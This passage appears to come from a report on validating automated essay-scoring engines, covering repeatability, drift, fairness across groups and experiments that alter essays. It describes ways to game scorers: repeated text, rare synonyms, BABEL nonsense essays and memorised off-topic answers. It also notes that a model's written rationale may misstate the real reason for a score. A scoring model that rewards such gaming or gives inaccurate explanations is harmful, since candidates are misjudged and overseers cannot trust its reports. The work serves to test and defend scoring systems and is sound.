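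Researchers studying newer engines often lack the data to compare engine scores with outside measures. Wilkens and colleagues left such measures out of their French study because they had no independent scores for the candidates, and they note that published essay collections rarely include any. A testing body can at least compare its engine's scores with the same candidates' reading and listening results.

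### Factor structure

Factor analysis tests whether a few underlying abilities could account for the correlations among many measures. Suppose counts of spelling and grammar errors correlate .6, word length and word rarity also correlate .6, and measures from different pairs correlate only .2. Two factors, accuracy and vocabulary, would explain this pattern better than one general writing ability.

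*Automated Subscores for TOEFL iBT Independent Essays* reports three factors in e-rater's features: word choice, grammatical conventions and fluency. This structure was quite stable across major language groups. Among people who had taken the test twice, separate scores for the three factors added information beyond the total score. Attali and Sinharay (2015), in *Automated Trait Scores for TOEFL Writing Tasks*, used a similar method to test whether a trait score on one writing task predicts the same trait on the other task better than the total score does.

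A stable factor shows that an engine measures something lasting about a writer, but not that the factor matters to good writing. It also can't reveal a quality that no feature measures, such as the strength of an argument. Adding scores from other parts of the test makes the analysis more informative. For example, an analysis of TOEFL's integrated essays that combined human and machine scores grouped the essay's content with reading and listening comprehension, while vocabulary and sentence conventions formed separate writing factors.

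### Why low correlations are hard to read

Bennett and Zhang also cite a 1999 study in which scores on the GRE's two essays correlated .38 with ratings of papers that students had written for their courses, and .34 with grades in writing courses. The outside measures have faults, such as differences in how strictly instructors grade, so these figures don't prove that the test measures little of value. If the essay scores had a reliability of .70 and the grades .50, the two would correlate only about .59 (the square root of .70 × .50) even if they measured exactly the same ability.

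Test scores may correlate weakly with grades because grades can reflect things that the test does not try to measure, such as subject knowledge, attendance or help from a tutor. A term paper written over three weeks with several revisions also draws on different skills from an essay written in half an hour. The sample can lower the correlation too. If a university rejects applicants with low scores, its data will include only students who scored well, and the differences between them are smaller and harder to predict.

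Comparing machine and human scores with the same outside measure, as Weigle did, removes part of the problem, because a poor measure lowers both correlations. But a poor measure also makes real differences between the scores harder to detect. If grades are so unreliable that no score could correlate above .40 with them, a good engine and a mediocre one might correlate at .36 and .30, and a study of 100 students could not reliably tell them apart. Testing bodies would learn more from a better measure, such as three lecturers' independent ratings of two papers from each student, than from adding hundreds of students with ordinary grades.

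## Experiments on what changes a machine's score

Grades and lecturers' judgements reflect many differences between students that nobody can control, but a testing body has far more control over test responses. It can change one thing in an essay or recording, or nothing, then resubmit it to the engine and check whether the score changes or stays the same as it should under the rubric. This compares scores for the same response, so differences in ability between candidates don't affect the result.

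*Systems and Methods for Evaluating Susceptibility of Automated Scoring Engines* (Higgins, Bejar and colleagues, 2019), an ETS patent, sets out the basic design. The engine scores a set of responses, software alters each one, the engine scores the altered versions, and the experimenter compares the two sets of scores. The experimenter has to decide in advance how each change should affect the score. The table shows these expected effects for an essay on banning cars, under a rubric that rewards argument, evidence, organisation and correct language.

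| Change to the essay | What the score should do |
|---|---|
| None | Stay the same |
| Add a second copy of the whole essay | Stay the same or fall |
| Put the paragraphs in random order | Fall |
| Replace sound evidence with invented statistics | Fall |
| Swap plain words for rarer ones with the same meaning | Change little |
| Submit it as the answer to another question | Fall to the bottom of the scale |

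The table would be different for another construct. For example, correcting the spelling should raise this essay's score slightly, but it shouldn't change the score of an answer on a science test.

### Scoring the same response again

The simplest experiment is to score the same response repeatedly without changing anything. A feature-based engine gives the same score each time, because its regression formula always gives the same score for the same features. A prompted language model may give different scores. It calculates a probability for every possible next word, and the score is usually one of those words. If a model gives "4" a probability of .55 and "3" a probability of .45 for Ana's essay, ordinary sampling draws at random from these probabilities, so about 45 runs in 100 would return a 3. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. At zero, the software always takes the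 most probable word, which should give Ana a 4 every time.

Hosted models don't always behave this way. Servers process many customers' requests together, and *M-GATE* (2026), a paper on testing models' language skills, explains that the order of the calculations changes with the number of requests and the hardware. Because computers round their results, a different order produces slightly different probabilities, which occasionally reverse the ranking of two closely matched words. If the model writes a long chain of reasoning before its answer, an early reversal can change everything after it.

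*GYROval* (2026) cites a demonstration in which Thinking Machines Lab ran a large open-weight model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different outputs. When the lab used software that stopped the grouping of requests from affecting the arithmetic, all 1,000 outputs were identical. Settings that enforce identical outputs reduce the amount of work a system can do by about a third, and companies that host models don't currently guarantee them.

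Some reasoning models ignore the temperature setting. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study of models taking an economics exam, quotes DeepSeek's documentation on this point. Joanna Williamson also cites a 2024 study by Tate and colleagues in which a lower temperature made marks more variable for some models and some groups of students, though the reasons remain unclear.

These results help to explain why Casabianca and colleagues, with the temperature set to zero, got perfectly consistent scores from a fine-tuned Llama model but not from GPT-4. The difference may come from the servers rather than the fine-tuning, since a testing body can run Llama on its own machines, whereas GPT-4 runs on servers shared with other customers.

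Temperature zero can also hide a model's uncertainty without removing it. If Ben's essay has a probability of .45 for a 4 and .55 for a 3, it is almost indistinguishable from Ana's, but at temperature zero she gets a 4 and he gets a 3. Averaging many sampled scores would give her about 3.55 and him about 3.45. A programme that needs both repeatability and fine distinctions could calculate these averages directly from the probabilities, if the supplier reveals them.

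### Measuring repeatability

To measure repeatability, a testing body might score 1,000 essays twice. If 920 get the same score both times and the other 80 differ by one point, the mean squared difference is .08. Half of that comes from each run, so the variance of the engine's random error is .04. This is small compared with a human rater's error variance, which could easily be .30, but 80 candidates would have received a different score if the engine had run a minute later. For those near a university's minimum, that could decide the outcome. Casabianca and colleagues suggest setting a limit on such variation in advance, checking that no group of candidates is affected more than others, and telling users of the scores about it.

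Researchers often measure agreement among more than two runs with Fleiss' kappa, which counts exact matches and corrects for chance. *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026) reports values from .886 to .969 for repeated scoring by three versions of GPT-5.4 and by Gemini 3 Flash, even at a temperature of 1. Agreement between a single run and human raters was only .56 to .75. The models mostly repeated the same scores, right or wrong, so voting among several runs could remove few random errors.

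When a machine marks the same answers repeatedly, its marks can vary much more for essays than for short questions. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), researchers had DeepSeek-V3.2 mark 60 physics essays out of 20, six times each at temperature zero, through two hosting companies. Only about 10 per cent of the essays got the same mark every time, whereas marks for structured physics questions hardly changed.

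The rankings of the essays were more stable than the marks. Rankings from any two runs correlated at about .85, which on its own would have suggested that the marking was fairly sound, but their correlation with the human ranking was only about .1. Averaging more runs could raise this to about .11 at most (.1 divided by the square root of .85). The human marks may have been unreliable too, but correcting for a reliability as low as .50 would raise the figure only to about .15.

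### Fixed sets and drift

A supplier can also update a model without warning, and scoring the same responses twice in one day won't detect a later change. Testing bodies therefore need the engine to rescore a fixed set of responses in every scoring period, just as raters rescore old responses in a drift study.

Rescoring a fixed set of responses can detect small changes in a machine's scoring because the responses stay the same. If the change in score between two periods has a standard deviation of .4 across 400 essays, the standard error of the average change is .4 divided by the square root of 400, or .02, so a shift of .05 would stand out. Comparing this month's 400 candidates with last month's would be much less precise, with a standard error of about .07 if scores have a standard deviation of 1. A real difference between the two months might also mean only that stronger candidates had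 taken the test.

The average score can stay the same while the engine becomes stricter with short essays and more lenient with long ones, so the comparison also has to cover score levels and types of response. A shift may mean that the new model is more accurate, but a 4 would no longer mean what it meant last year, and the testing body would have to adjust the scale or return to the old model. Casabianca and colleagues add that the fixed set needs updating when the candidate population changes. The engine should score the old and new sets together at least once to avoid a gap in the record.

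### Stumping e-rater

In the ETS study *Stumping E-Rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) were concerned that ETS's own engine, e-rater, might score some essays inaccurately if it were the only scorer in a high-stakes test. They asked experts in writing, language technology and related fields to write essays they expected e-rater to score higher or lower than the essays deserved. Human raters scored the same essays for comparison.

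Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018) recount in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* that the experts found it easier to get a score that was too high than one that was too low. At the time, repeating the same paragraphs many times was enough to get an inflated score. Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2014), in a shorter account also called *Stumping e-rater*, report that later versions flag essays of this kind. Having experts attack an engine is a good way to find its weaknesses, but it doesn't show how often real candidates exploit them.

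Altering real essays gives a better idea of how much a particular trick changes the score. In a 2014 study that Cahill and colleagues describe, Bejar and colleagues replaced up to 5 per cent of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms. Between 80 and 90 per cent of e-rater's scores stayed the same. Perelman (2020), in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, objects that 5 per cent is only 10 words in a 200-word essay. The objection is fair, since a candidate who had memorised a list of impressive words could use many more.

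In 2014, Higgins and Heilman made short answers longer, reused words from the question, or added general academic vocabulary, then sent the altered answers to three engines that had done well in a public competition. Some changes had large effects on scores, but the size varied greatly between engines, and they concluded that nobody could predict it from an engine's design alone. A testing body therefore has to run the experiments on its own engine.

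### Perelman's nonsense essays

In 2014 Perelman and three undergraduates went further and wrote a program, the BABEL Generator, that takes up to three keywords and produces grammatical, elaborate but completely incoherent essays. One of them contains the sentence "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration." Perelman submitted 19 pairs of these essays to a practice website on which e-rater scored GRE tasks. All 38 got between 4 and 6 on the six-point scale, and 16 got a 6. Fourteen of those 16 were between 950 and 999 words long.

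In Perelman's view, the results show that e-rater does not measure writing under any reasonable definition. They prove that an essay could get the top score without making sense, which seriously undermines any claim that the engine scored argument. They don't show that it scored ordinary essays badly, because people who can write 950 grammatical words under time pressure usually have something to say. The concern is candidates who make some sense but pad their essays and fill them with rare words.

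Cahill and colleagues at ETS responded by training a classifier to tell Babel essays from essays written in good faith, using features that e-rater already calculated. It was 100 per cent accurate. They then ran it on 434,656 essays from real tests, and it flagged 76, or about one in 5,700. Human experts had already given all 76 the lowest score or judged them impossible to score.

Perelman called the detector a solution in search of a problem, since no candidate could run his program during a test. He had written it to expose a weakness, which filtering out its essays does not fix. By his reading of ETS's data, the updated e-rater still gave many of the nonsense essays moderate or high scores, including almost entirely 5s on one task from an English test. Perelman is right that the detector recognises one generator's style, not nonsense in general. Cahill and colleagues acknowledged this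 when they warned that the generator was just one gaming strategy. They also tested a broader measure of how closely the words in an essay are related in meaning, but it separated nonsense essays from genuine ones only to some degree, depending on the task.

### Altered essays and newer engines

Neural engines have weaknesses too, though not exactly the same ones as earlier engines. *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems* (2020) covers five engines, from feature-based to deep learning, and reports that replacing as much as a quarter of an essay with unrelated text did not lower the scores they gave. The BERT engines that Lottridge and colleagues tested gave too much credit to shuffled words and off-topic essays and, according to Yaneva and von Davier, to on-topic nonsense written in complex language. The BERT engines did better than the feature-based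 engine only on essays that contained the same text twice.

This last result did not hold for a related model. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness in LLM based Automated Essay Scoring*, Ravindran and Choi (2025) fine-tuned DeBERTa, a successor to BERT, on 15,528 American school essays. Its scores on 10,356 other essays reached a quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) of .87 with human scores, well above the usual threshold. But when Ravindran and Choi appended a copy of each essay to itself, nearly 80 per cent of the scores rose by at least a point. The gains were largest for essays that raters had scored 3 or 4, where a point is most likely to matter.

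BERT may have looked safer only because the second copy of a long essay often lies beyond its 512-token limit, whereas Ravindran and Choi's version of DeBERTa accepts up to 24,528 tokens. DeBERTa's high QWK did not reveal the problem, because genuine essays contain few repeated pages and their length is a fairly reliable sign of quality.

In *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, Walsh and Ivan (2026), who work for the Canadian testing company Acuity Insights, ran similar experiments on a newer kind of engine. It used GPT-5 models to judge features of each answer and a regression to combine them into a score. The test asks students how they would handle a situation, such as a dispute between two project leaders. It measures skills like collaboration, so spelling and style are outside the construct. Walsh and Ivan altered 545 answers, which averaged 54 words. The table gives average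 changes in score for both engines.

| Change | DeBERTa engine, essays scored 1–6 | GPT-5 engine, answers scored 1–5 |
|---|---|---|
| Add a second copy | +.93 | −.29 |
| Add a third copy as well | +1.28 | Not tested |
| Shuffle the words | −2.10 | Not tested |
| Shuffle the blocks of text between line breaks | −.06 | Not tested |
| Add an impressive but empty passage | −.05 | Not tested |
| Restate the scenario | Not tested | +.01 |
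| Add a stock sentence about being respectful | Not tested | +.17 |
| Attach the answer to another question about the same skill | Not tested | −.73 |
| Attach it to a question about a different skill | Not tested | −1.42 |

The GPT-5 engine responded to copying as a rubric would require. If a feature records whether the student suggests a way to resolve the conflict, repeating the suggestion adds nothing. This is encouraging, but the engines differ in several ways at once, and a 54-word answer has little room for problems of structure. Reordering an essay's parts barely changed the DeBERTa engine's scores, which is worrying for a test of organisation. But raters should have scored some of the shuffled essays too, because moving a paragraph in a loosely organised school essay may not make it much worse.

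Walsh and Ivan also introduced random errors into up to half the characters. Scores barely changed until about a third of the characters were wrong, at which point a person could hardly read the text. They cite earlier research in which spelling errors strongly affected human raters' scores. When a test is not meant to measure spelling, an engine that ignores it may follow the rubric better than human raters do.

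Two of their results are less reassuring than their summary. They found that the complexity of the wording made little difference to scores within a range of about six school grades, but answers rewritten for a third-grade reader averaged 2.89, compared with 3.22 for those rewritten for a thirteenth-grade reader. The simplest versions were also 12 words shorter than the originals, so simplifying the wording may have removed some content too. The stock sentence raised the average score and narrowed the spread, which suggests that weak answers gained more from it than strong ones.

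Off-topic answers are the harder problem. Only 35 per cent of answers written for a question about a different skill got the lowest possible score. Answers written for another question about the same skill averaged 2.38, so a student who memorised one answer about teamwork could still get a middling score on any teamwork question. A strong language model of late 2026 would easily recognise a Babel essay as nonsense, so a fluent, sensible answer to a slightly different question is a much better test of it.

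### Finding atypical responses and referring them to people

Because no engine handles all unusual responses correctly, Walsh and Ivan still recommend a separate system to flag them. E-rater has flags, which ETS calls advisories, for essays that are off topic, are excessively repetitive, restate the question, or are far too long or short. An advisory means the score is unreliable, and in high-stakes tests the essay typically goes to a human rater.

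Cahill and colleagues summarise a 2018 framework by Yoon and colleagues in which software can check essays and spoken responses for problems at three stages. At input, it can catch an empty file or a silent recording. While the engine calculates its features, it can catch copied text, and the Babel detector works just after this stage. When the engine produces the score, it can catch a response that is too unlike the training responses for the score to be trustworthy.

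Flagged responses should go to people rather than automatically receive a zero, because most flags can be false alarms. If 200 of 100,000 essays are atypical, and a filter catches 90 per cent of them but also flags 1 per cent of ordinary essays, it will flag 180 atypical essays and 998 ordinary ones. About 85 per cent of the flags will then be false alarms. Having people read those essays would cost some money, but giving every flagged essay a zero would wrongly take marks from almost 1,000 candidates.

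The engine still scores the 20 essays that the filter misses, so it needs some resistance to gaming too. *Enhancing Security and Strengthening Defenses in Automated Short-Answer Grading Systems* (2025) reports that training a medical scoring system on gamed answers made it harder to fool, and that combining several models helped further. Such training includes only the tricks that developers have thought of. They can test how well the resistance extends to other tricks by leaving one kind out of the training data and trying it on the trained engine.

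Partial alterations are the hardest to catch. *Transformer-based Joint Modelling for Automatic Essay Scoring and Off-Topic Detection* (2024) trained one model to both score essays and detect off-topic ones. The model had trouble with essays that repeated only a few sentences, because these looked almost the same as ordinary ones. Programmes that use prompted models also need to test them on responses containing instructions aimed at the model.

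Pearson's *Maintaining test integrity through integration of human judgement and AI systems* argues more broadly that its English test, PTE Academic, needs expert judgement alongside automated systems because test preparation changes what candidates write and say. An experimenter who knows what coaching schools currently teach can choose more realistic alterations than one who has to guess.

### Saliency maps

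Altering a response shows whether the score changes, but not always which parts of an ordinary essay produced its score. Saliency maps are meant to highlight the words that most influenced a score. Some methods, such as LIME, delete words and rescore the essay. A related method, SHAP, estimates the average effect of adding a word to many combinations of the other words.

The difference matters when either of two parts of an essay can earn the same point. If an engine adds one point to any essay that contains evidence, and an essay contains two pieces of it, deleting either piece alone doesn't change the score, which would suggest that neither matters. SHAP also uses the essay's score with both pieces removed. Adding one piece back raises that score by a point, and adding the other then changes nothing. Each piece comes first in half of the possible orders, so SHAP credits each with half a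 point.

Researchers often check such maps against people's opinions of which words matter. In the trial on crisis messages, two human annotators agreed on 88 per cent of words, with a kappa of .71. LIME matched the annotators on 68 per cent of words (kappa .22), and integrated gradients matched them on 76 per cent (kappa .37).

These figures are hard to interpret because they measure whether the map looks sensible to people. If an engine relied on the wrong words, an accurate map of its behaviour would disagree with the annotators. A better check is to delete the ten words the map ranks highest and, separately, ten random words, and compare the effects on the score. Joanna Williamson warns that many explanation methods use a simpler model to describe the original one, and that the simpler model can be wrong about it.

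### Edits that follow the rubric

Deleting words leaves broken sentences, which few essays in the training data resemble. A counterfactual edit produces a plausible essay that differs from the original in one respect. *Beyond Agreement* (2024) tests how such edits, made with a language model and fixed rules, change the scores given by BERT-like models and large language models. Models that agreed more closely with human scores did not necessarily respond better to the qualities in the rubric. The large language models responded broadly to those qualities, and their written feedback reflected much of what the researchers had changed. Scored examples and fine-tuning brought the large language models' scores closer to human ones.

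Editing responses is more useful for a validity argument than a saliency map, because an edit can correspond to a line of the rubric. An experimenter can weaken the evidence in 200 essays, leave the grammar alone and see whether the scores fall. A language model asked to weaken an argument may also shorten it or simplify the vocabulary, so the experimenter should compare length and word choice before and after the edit and ask raters to score both versions.

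### Reasons written by the model

Prompted models provide a third kind of explanation because they write reasons for their scores in plain language. *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (Hua, Jiao and Song, 2025) compares such reasons with a human rater's, using 30 emails that American students of Chinese had written for an Advanced Placement task. Seven models scored the emails on a scale from 0 to 6. The researchers turned each rationale into an embedding and measured its similarity to the rater's, where 1 means that the two embeddings point in the same direction.

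The table covers six of the models. The seventh, Gemini 2.0, had only one essay in the last column.

| Model | QWK with the rater | Similarity, same score | Similarity, one point apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | .86 | .45 | .46 |
| GPT-4 | .83 | .43 | .48 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | .80 | .57 | .62 |
| OpenAI o1 | .66 | .60 | .61 |
| GPT-3.5 | .63 | .46 | .54 |
| Gemini 1.5 | .44 | .45 | .42 |

For five of these six models, Hua and colleagues' figures show that rationales were less similar when the scores matched, although they conclude that rationales were consistently more similar. The models that agreed best with the rater also didn't write the most similar rationales. GPT-4o had the highest QWK and one of the lowest similarities. With 30 essays, the small differences may be due to chance, but these results don't suggest that similar rationales go with similar scores.

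The measure may partly explain this result. Before comparing the rationales, the researchers used a standard list to remove common words, including "not", so "The email does not address the question" and "the email does address the question" would look identical. Embeddings also tend to reflect a text's topic more than its verdict. The models had seen examples that the same rater had scored, which could make their reasons sound like the rater's. Only one rater's reasons were available, so the study could not measure how similar two people's reasons would have been.

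Even a rationale identical to an expert's might not describe how the model arrived at its score. Language models write one word after another, so reasons written after the score cannot have influenced it. Reasons written first can affect the score but don't necessarily do so, as Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 (cited by Joanna Williamson). An engine might mark an essay down for being short, then attribute the lower score to thin evidence, which is common in short essays.

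An experimenter can test whether a rationale gives the real reason for a score by changing what the rationale cites. If the rationale is that Ana lost a point because a statistic doesn't support her claim, the experimenter replaces the statistic with one that does, keeps the sentence the same length and scores the essay again. The score should usually rise if the evidence was the reason. The experimenter should also make an equally large edit that the rationale gives no reason to expect will change the score, such as replacing one example of a busy street with another.

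Editing one essay is not enough to show whether a model's rationales describe something that affects its scores. Ordinary variation between runs could change the score by one point, and rounding to a whole number may hide a real effect. If an edit raises the model's estimate from 3.6 to 4.2, for example, the essay gets a 4 both times. Averaging over many essays solves both problems. If correcting the cited weakness in 200 essays raises the average score by .45 and the comparison edits raise it by .05, the rationales describe something that affects the scores. They probably don't if the increases are .08 and .05.

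A rationale can pass this test and still be incomplete. An engine's score may depend on both evidence and length while its rationale covers only evidence, because the rubric doesn't include length. The experimenter therefore also has to change qualities that the rationales omit, starting with those the engine should ignore. If cutting a few redundant sentences from Ana's essay lowers the score as much as damaging her evidence does, the rationale is correct about the evidence but omits an equally important reason for her score.

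## Comparisons between groups of test takers

Experiments on altered responses can show that an engine gives lower scores to short essays or informal wording, but not which groups of test takers tend to write that way. If some groups do so more than others, their members may get lower scores than equally good writers in other groups. Testing bodies look for these differences by comparing machine and human scores for each group.

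### When a gap is bias

A difference between two groups' average scores is not evidence of bias on its own. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) used a public collection of 12,100 TOEFL essays from 2006 and 2007. Human raters had placed 61 per cent of the essays by German speakers in the top of three bands, but only 17 per cent of those by Japanese speakers. German is much closer to English than Japanese is, so the German speakers probably wrote better English on average, and an engine that gave both groups the same average score would probably be inaccurate.

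An engine is biased if it gives different scores to people of equal ability from different groups. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 1, and human raters give two equally large groups the same average, 3.00. The engine gives one group an average of 3.10 and the other 2.88. Its overall average is 2.99, so the standardised mean difference (SMD) from the human scores is −.01, well within the usual limit of .15. But the two groups' averages differ by .22. If a university requires a 3.5 and scores are normally distributed, about 34 per cent of the first group and 27 per cent of the second will qualify. With human scoring, 31 per cent of each group would qualify.

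Williamson, Xi and Breyer, who set the overall limit, recommended a stricter limit for each group. According to *Evaluating Fairness of Automated Scoring in Educational Measurement* (Johnson & McCaffrey, 2023), the SMD within a group should be smaller than .10 in either direction. The engine in the example fails, with SMDs of .10 and −.12. An engine with SMDs of .09 and −.09 would pass even though the two SMDs differ by .18, so a testing body should also compare the groups with each other.

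### Comparing people with the same true score

The example is simple because both groups have the same human average. When the averages differ, SMDs can mislead in both directions.

Suppose group A's true scores average 3.5 and group B's average 2.5. Most engines pull scores towards the middle. Suppose one gives essays with a true score of T an average of 3 + .8 × (T − 3). An essay with a true score of 4 then gets about 3.8 whichever group its writer is in, which is fair in the sense that matters here. But group A's average falls to 3.4 and group B's rises to 2.6, so the SMDs are −.10 and .10 and the engine fails the check. If the engine also adds .1 to every essay from group A and subtracts .1 from every essay from group B, the averages return to 3.5 and 2.5 and both SMDs are zero. The engine then passes the check, although it gives a writer in group A .2 more than an equally good writer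 in group B.

Comparing engine scores for people who got the same human rating can be misleading, because human ratings contain error. Suppose the mean rating is 3.5 in group A and 2.5 in group B, and ratings have a reliability of .70 within each group. A rating of 3 is then more likely to be too low for someone from group A and too high for someone from group B. The people who got a 3 have average true scores of about 3.15 in group A and 2.85 in group B, so even an engine that gave every essay its true score would seem to favour group A by .30.

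Researchers try to compare people from different groups who have the same true score. Johnson and McCaffrey recommend two methods, both of which need two human ratings for at least some responses. The first regresses the machine's score on the human rating and group membership, using the double ratings to estimate and adjust for rater error. The second treats the true score as a hidden variable behind both human and machine scores, and tests whether its relation to the machine's score is the same in every group. *Psychometric Methods to Evaluate Measurement and Algorithmic Bias in Automated Scoring* (Johnson, Liu and McCaffrey, 2022) proposed a third method, which combines the human and machine scores into one statistic that keeps all the information they contain about the true score.

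Johnson and McCaffrey tried their methods on three reading questions, each with about 16,000 to 18,500 responses from American middle-school students. They used a deliberately crude engine that based scores only on which pairs of characters a response contained. At the same true score, the largest gap between any two ethnic groups was .06 standard deviations on one question, .10 on another, and .32 (.22 points on a four-point scale) on the third, which asked students to argue which of two positions was more persuasive. Asian students gained the most, and American Indian and Alaska Native students lost the most.

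Unfairness was statistically significant on all three questions under one of the two methods. With samples this large, even trivial gaps are significant, so the size of the gaps matters more than their significance. The engine was also least accurate on the third question, with a PRMSE of .62 against .78 and .68 on the others. This fits Casabianca and colleagues' general point that the more weakly an engine's scores correlate with true scores, the more they can reflect irrelevant differences, including ones associated with group membership.

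### Finding where a gap comes from

Differential feature functioning occurs when one of the engine's features differs between groups even among people with the same overall score. Johnson and McCaffrey looked for it on the third question by comparing students with equal true scores. The five character pairs that most favoured Asian students over American Indian and Alaska Native students were "pr", "ua", "id", "tw" and "mo". Four of these came from words in the question, such as "two distinct sides" and "more persuasive", which Asian students repeated more often. Asian students also used a wider range of character pairs (127 on average, against 82), which was worth about .07 points because the engine tended to give pairs positive weights. Subject experts must decide whether repeating the question's words is part of a good answer.

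Checking an engine's features for bias is less reliable when people are matched on the engine's own score. If an engine adds up two features and one of them is 0.2 too high for group A, then among people with the same total, those in group A will have lower values on the other feature on average. That feature will look biased against them even though it is sound. If both features are 0.2 too high for group A, neither will look biased.

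Differential item functioning is an older check that doesn't need human scores for the essay. It compares test takers from different groups who have the same total score. Suppose that at one total score, 60 of 100 candidates in group A and 50 of 100 in group B get at least a 4 on the essay. The odds are 60 to 40 and 50 to 50, so the odds ratio is 1.5. The usual procedure repeats this comparison at each level of total score and tests whether the ratio is 1 throughout. A ratio above 1 may have a cause other than bias, such as better teaching of writing in group A, so experts review the flagged questions before removing any.

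Small groups are a problem for all these methods. Suppose the differences between machine and human scores have a standard deviation of .7, and the engine seems to underscore a group of 40 people by .20. The standard error is .11, so the real gap could be close to zero or nearly .40. Empirical Bayes methods adjust such an estimate using data from the other groups. If real gaps across groups have a standard deviation of about .06, the estimate for this group shrinks from −.20 to about −.05, while for a group of 4,000 it would shrink only to −.19. *An Empirical Bayesian Approach for Testing the Fairness of Automated Scoring* (2025) reports that a test of this kind works better with small samples than traditional ones do. But if an engine underscores one small group much more than the rest, shrinkage will make the gap look smaller than it is until more data arrive.

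### What studies of essay engines have found

*Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays* (Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali, 2012) compared e-rater with human raters by gender, ethnicity and country. Chinese test takers got relatively higher scores from e-rater than from human raters, and speakers of Arabic and Hindi got relatively lower ones. E-rater has changed since then. The study also relied on standardized mean differences, so some of the differences it found may reflect the groups' average scores.

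Kwako and Ormerod (2024), in *Can Language Models Guess Your Identity?*, fine-tuned XLNet, a neural model that can process long texts, on essays by American students in grades 6 to 12. On 10,356 other essays, its scores agreed with human scores at a QWK of .86. Kwako and Ormerod then weighted the data so that the groups they compared had the same distribution of human scores. XLNet scored girls .06 standard deviations higher than boys, and Black students .07 lower than White students. Gaps for poorer students and English learners were slightly larger (.10) but not statistically significant.

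They concluded that XLNet magnified differences already present in the human scores. But they matched students on human scores that contain error, so even a perfect engine would have shown gaps in the same direction. Two raters agreed on these essays with a QWK of .745, so a final score based on both might have a reliability of about .85. If two groups' true scores were half a standard deviation apart, matching on that score would leave a gap of .07 or .08 standard deviations between them. The study therefore neither shows nor rules out that XLNet added bias.

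XLNet's errors also varied by topic. It scored essays on driverless cars .22 standard deviations higher than people did, and essays on community service .11 lower. Debelak and Ziegler (2026), in *Testing standards for AI-based scores in automated essay scoring*, found that a smaller neural model's accuracy also differed by topic. Such errors can create score gaps between groups if, for example, one school district assigns a topic that the model scores leniently and another assigns one that it scores severely.

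Gayed tested a more recent model, Google's Gemma 3, which he had fine-tuned on 480 essays about two other topics. It placed 78 per cent of the TOEFL essays in the same band as the human raters did. But within each band, it gave higher scores to essays by speakers of German, French, Italian and Spanish than to essays by speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Of the essays that raters had placed in the low band, Gemma placed 52 per cent of those by European writers in a higher band, but only 34 per cent of those by East Asian writers.

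Gayed acknowledges that the European writers in a band may really have been better, because each band covers a range of scores. If human scores are normally distributed in each region and have a reliability of .80, the gaps that even a perfect engine would show from this cause alone can be roughly estimated from the share of essays in each band.

| Human band | Gap Gemma showed, in points | Gap expected from a perfect engine |
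|---|---|---|
| Low | .21 | .11 |
| Medium | .33 | .17 |
| High | .30 | .23 |

At least half of each gap may therefore come from the comparison itself. The rest, about a tenth of a point, could be bias. The number of training essays from each group doesn't explain it, since Korean speakers wrote 56 and Spanish speakers 52, yet their gaps went in opposite directions. However, the raters who scored the 480 training essays may have been stricter with some groups. Gemma's gap also disadvantages Chinese speakers, whom e-rater favoured, so a testing body can't assume that a new engine will have the same gaps as the old one.

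Wilkens and colleagues report more reassuring results from their French certification test. They found no overall bias by gender, language or task, only small and unstable effects among essays on which raters agreed weakly. They also found no bias in their new collection, but with 961 essays they could have detected only fairly large gaps.

### Whether a model can tell who wrote an essay

Testing bodies usually withhold candidates' identities from whoever scores their essays. In an ETS experiment by Johnson and Zhang (2024), GPT-4o scored American school essays with the same guide as human raters. According to The Hechinger Report, neither the raters nor the model knew the students' race or ethnicity. Withholding this information prevents a scorer from reacting to it directly, but the writing may still contain clues to a student's background.

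To look for such clues, Kwako and Ormerod tried to predict students' backgrounds from XLNet's internal representation of each essay. Their predictions were mostly little better than chance, except that they could predict English-learner status on one topic with a kappa of .75. Finding this information inside a model does not show that the model uses it for scoring. A model that represents essay quality will also carry some information about any group whose essays are weaker on average.

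*Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025) reported that when GPT-4o correctly guessed a student's first-language background, its scoring errors were larger for non-native writers than for native ones. When it guessed wrongly, they were smaller. Recognising a writer as non-native may have caused the errors, or essays with many unusual phrases may be both easier to identify as non-native and harder to score. An experimenter could separate these explanations by having the model score the same essays with a true statement, a false statement or no statement about the writer's first language.

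Other studies of prompted models have found modest gaps. *Bridging the LLM Accessibility Divide?* (2025) compared eight models' errors by race and age and found relatively little bias in seven. On commentaries and suggestions, though, several models had differences of up to 5 per cent between groups.

Differences in style could lead to score gaps between groups even if the scoring model does not recognise any group. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that two models penalised informal language more than any other style feature tested, in mathematics and programming as well as essays, even when instructed not to. The proposed explanation is that models learn mostly from formal text and come to associate informality with poor quality. The penalty is irrelevant to the construct in a mathematics answer, but it may be legitimate in an academic essay if the rubric requires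 a formal style.

### When the human scores are biased

All comparisons with human scores, including those that use true scores, depend on the raters being fair. Suppose raters deduct .2 from essays that use phrasing common in group B, although the rubric doesn't mention style. The true scores then contain the same penalty. An engine that copies the raters exactly will have an SMD of zero and no gap at equal true scores. An engine that doesn't penalise the phrasing will seem to favour group B by .2 and fail the .10 limit, so a testing body that relied on these statistics would choose the biased engine.

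Johnson and McCaffrey insist on checking the raters for bias first. If a few raters are biased and responses go to raters at random, their bias mostly looks like random error. Mixing in responses that experts have already scored can expose those raters, unless the experts share the bias. Kwako and Ormerod therefore make only relative claims, and note that XLNet could be fairer than its raters even though it magnified the gaps between groups in their scores.

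To test the human scores, a testing body needs evidence that doesn't come from the same raters. It could rewrite 200 essays so that only the phrasing changes, then give each version to different raters who don't know about the experiment. If the versions in group B's usual phrasing score lower, the raters are penalising something outside the rubric. The testing body could also run a differential item functioning analysis that matches test takers on their reading and listening scores, but those sections have to be fair too, and some groups may really be better at reading than writing.

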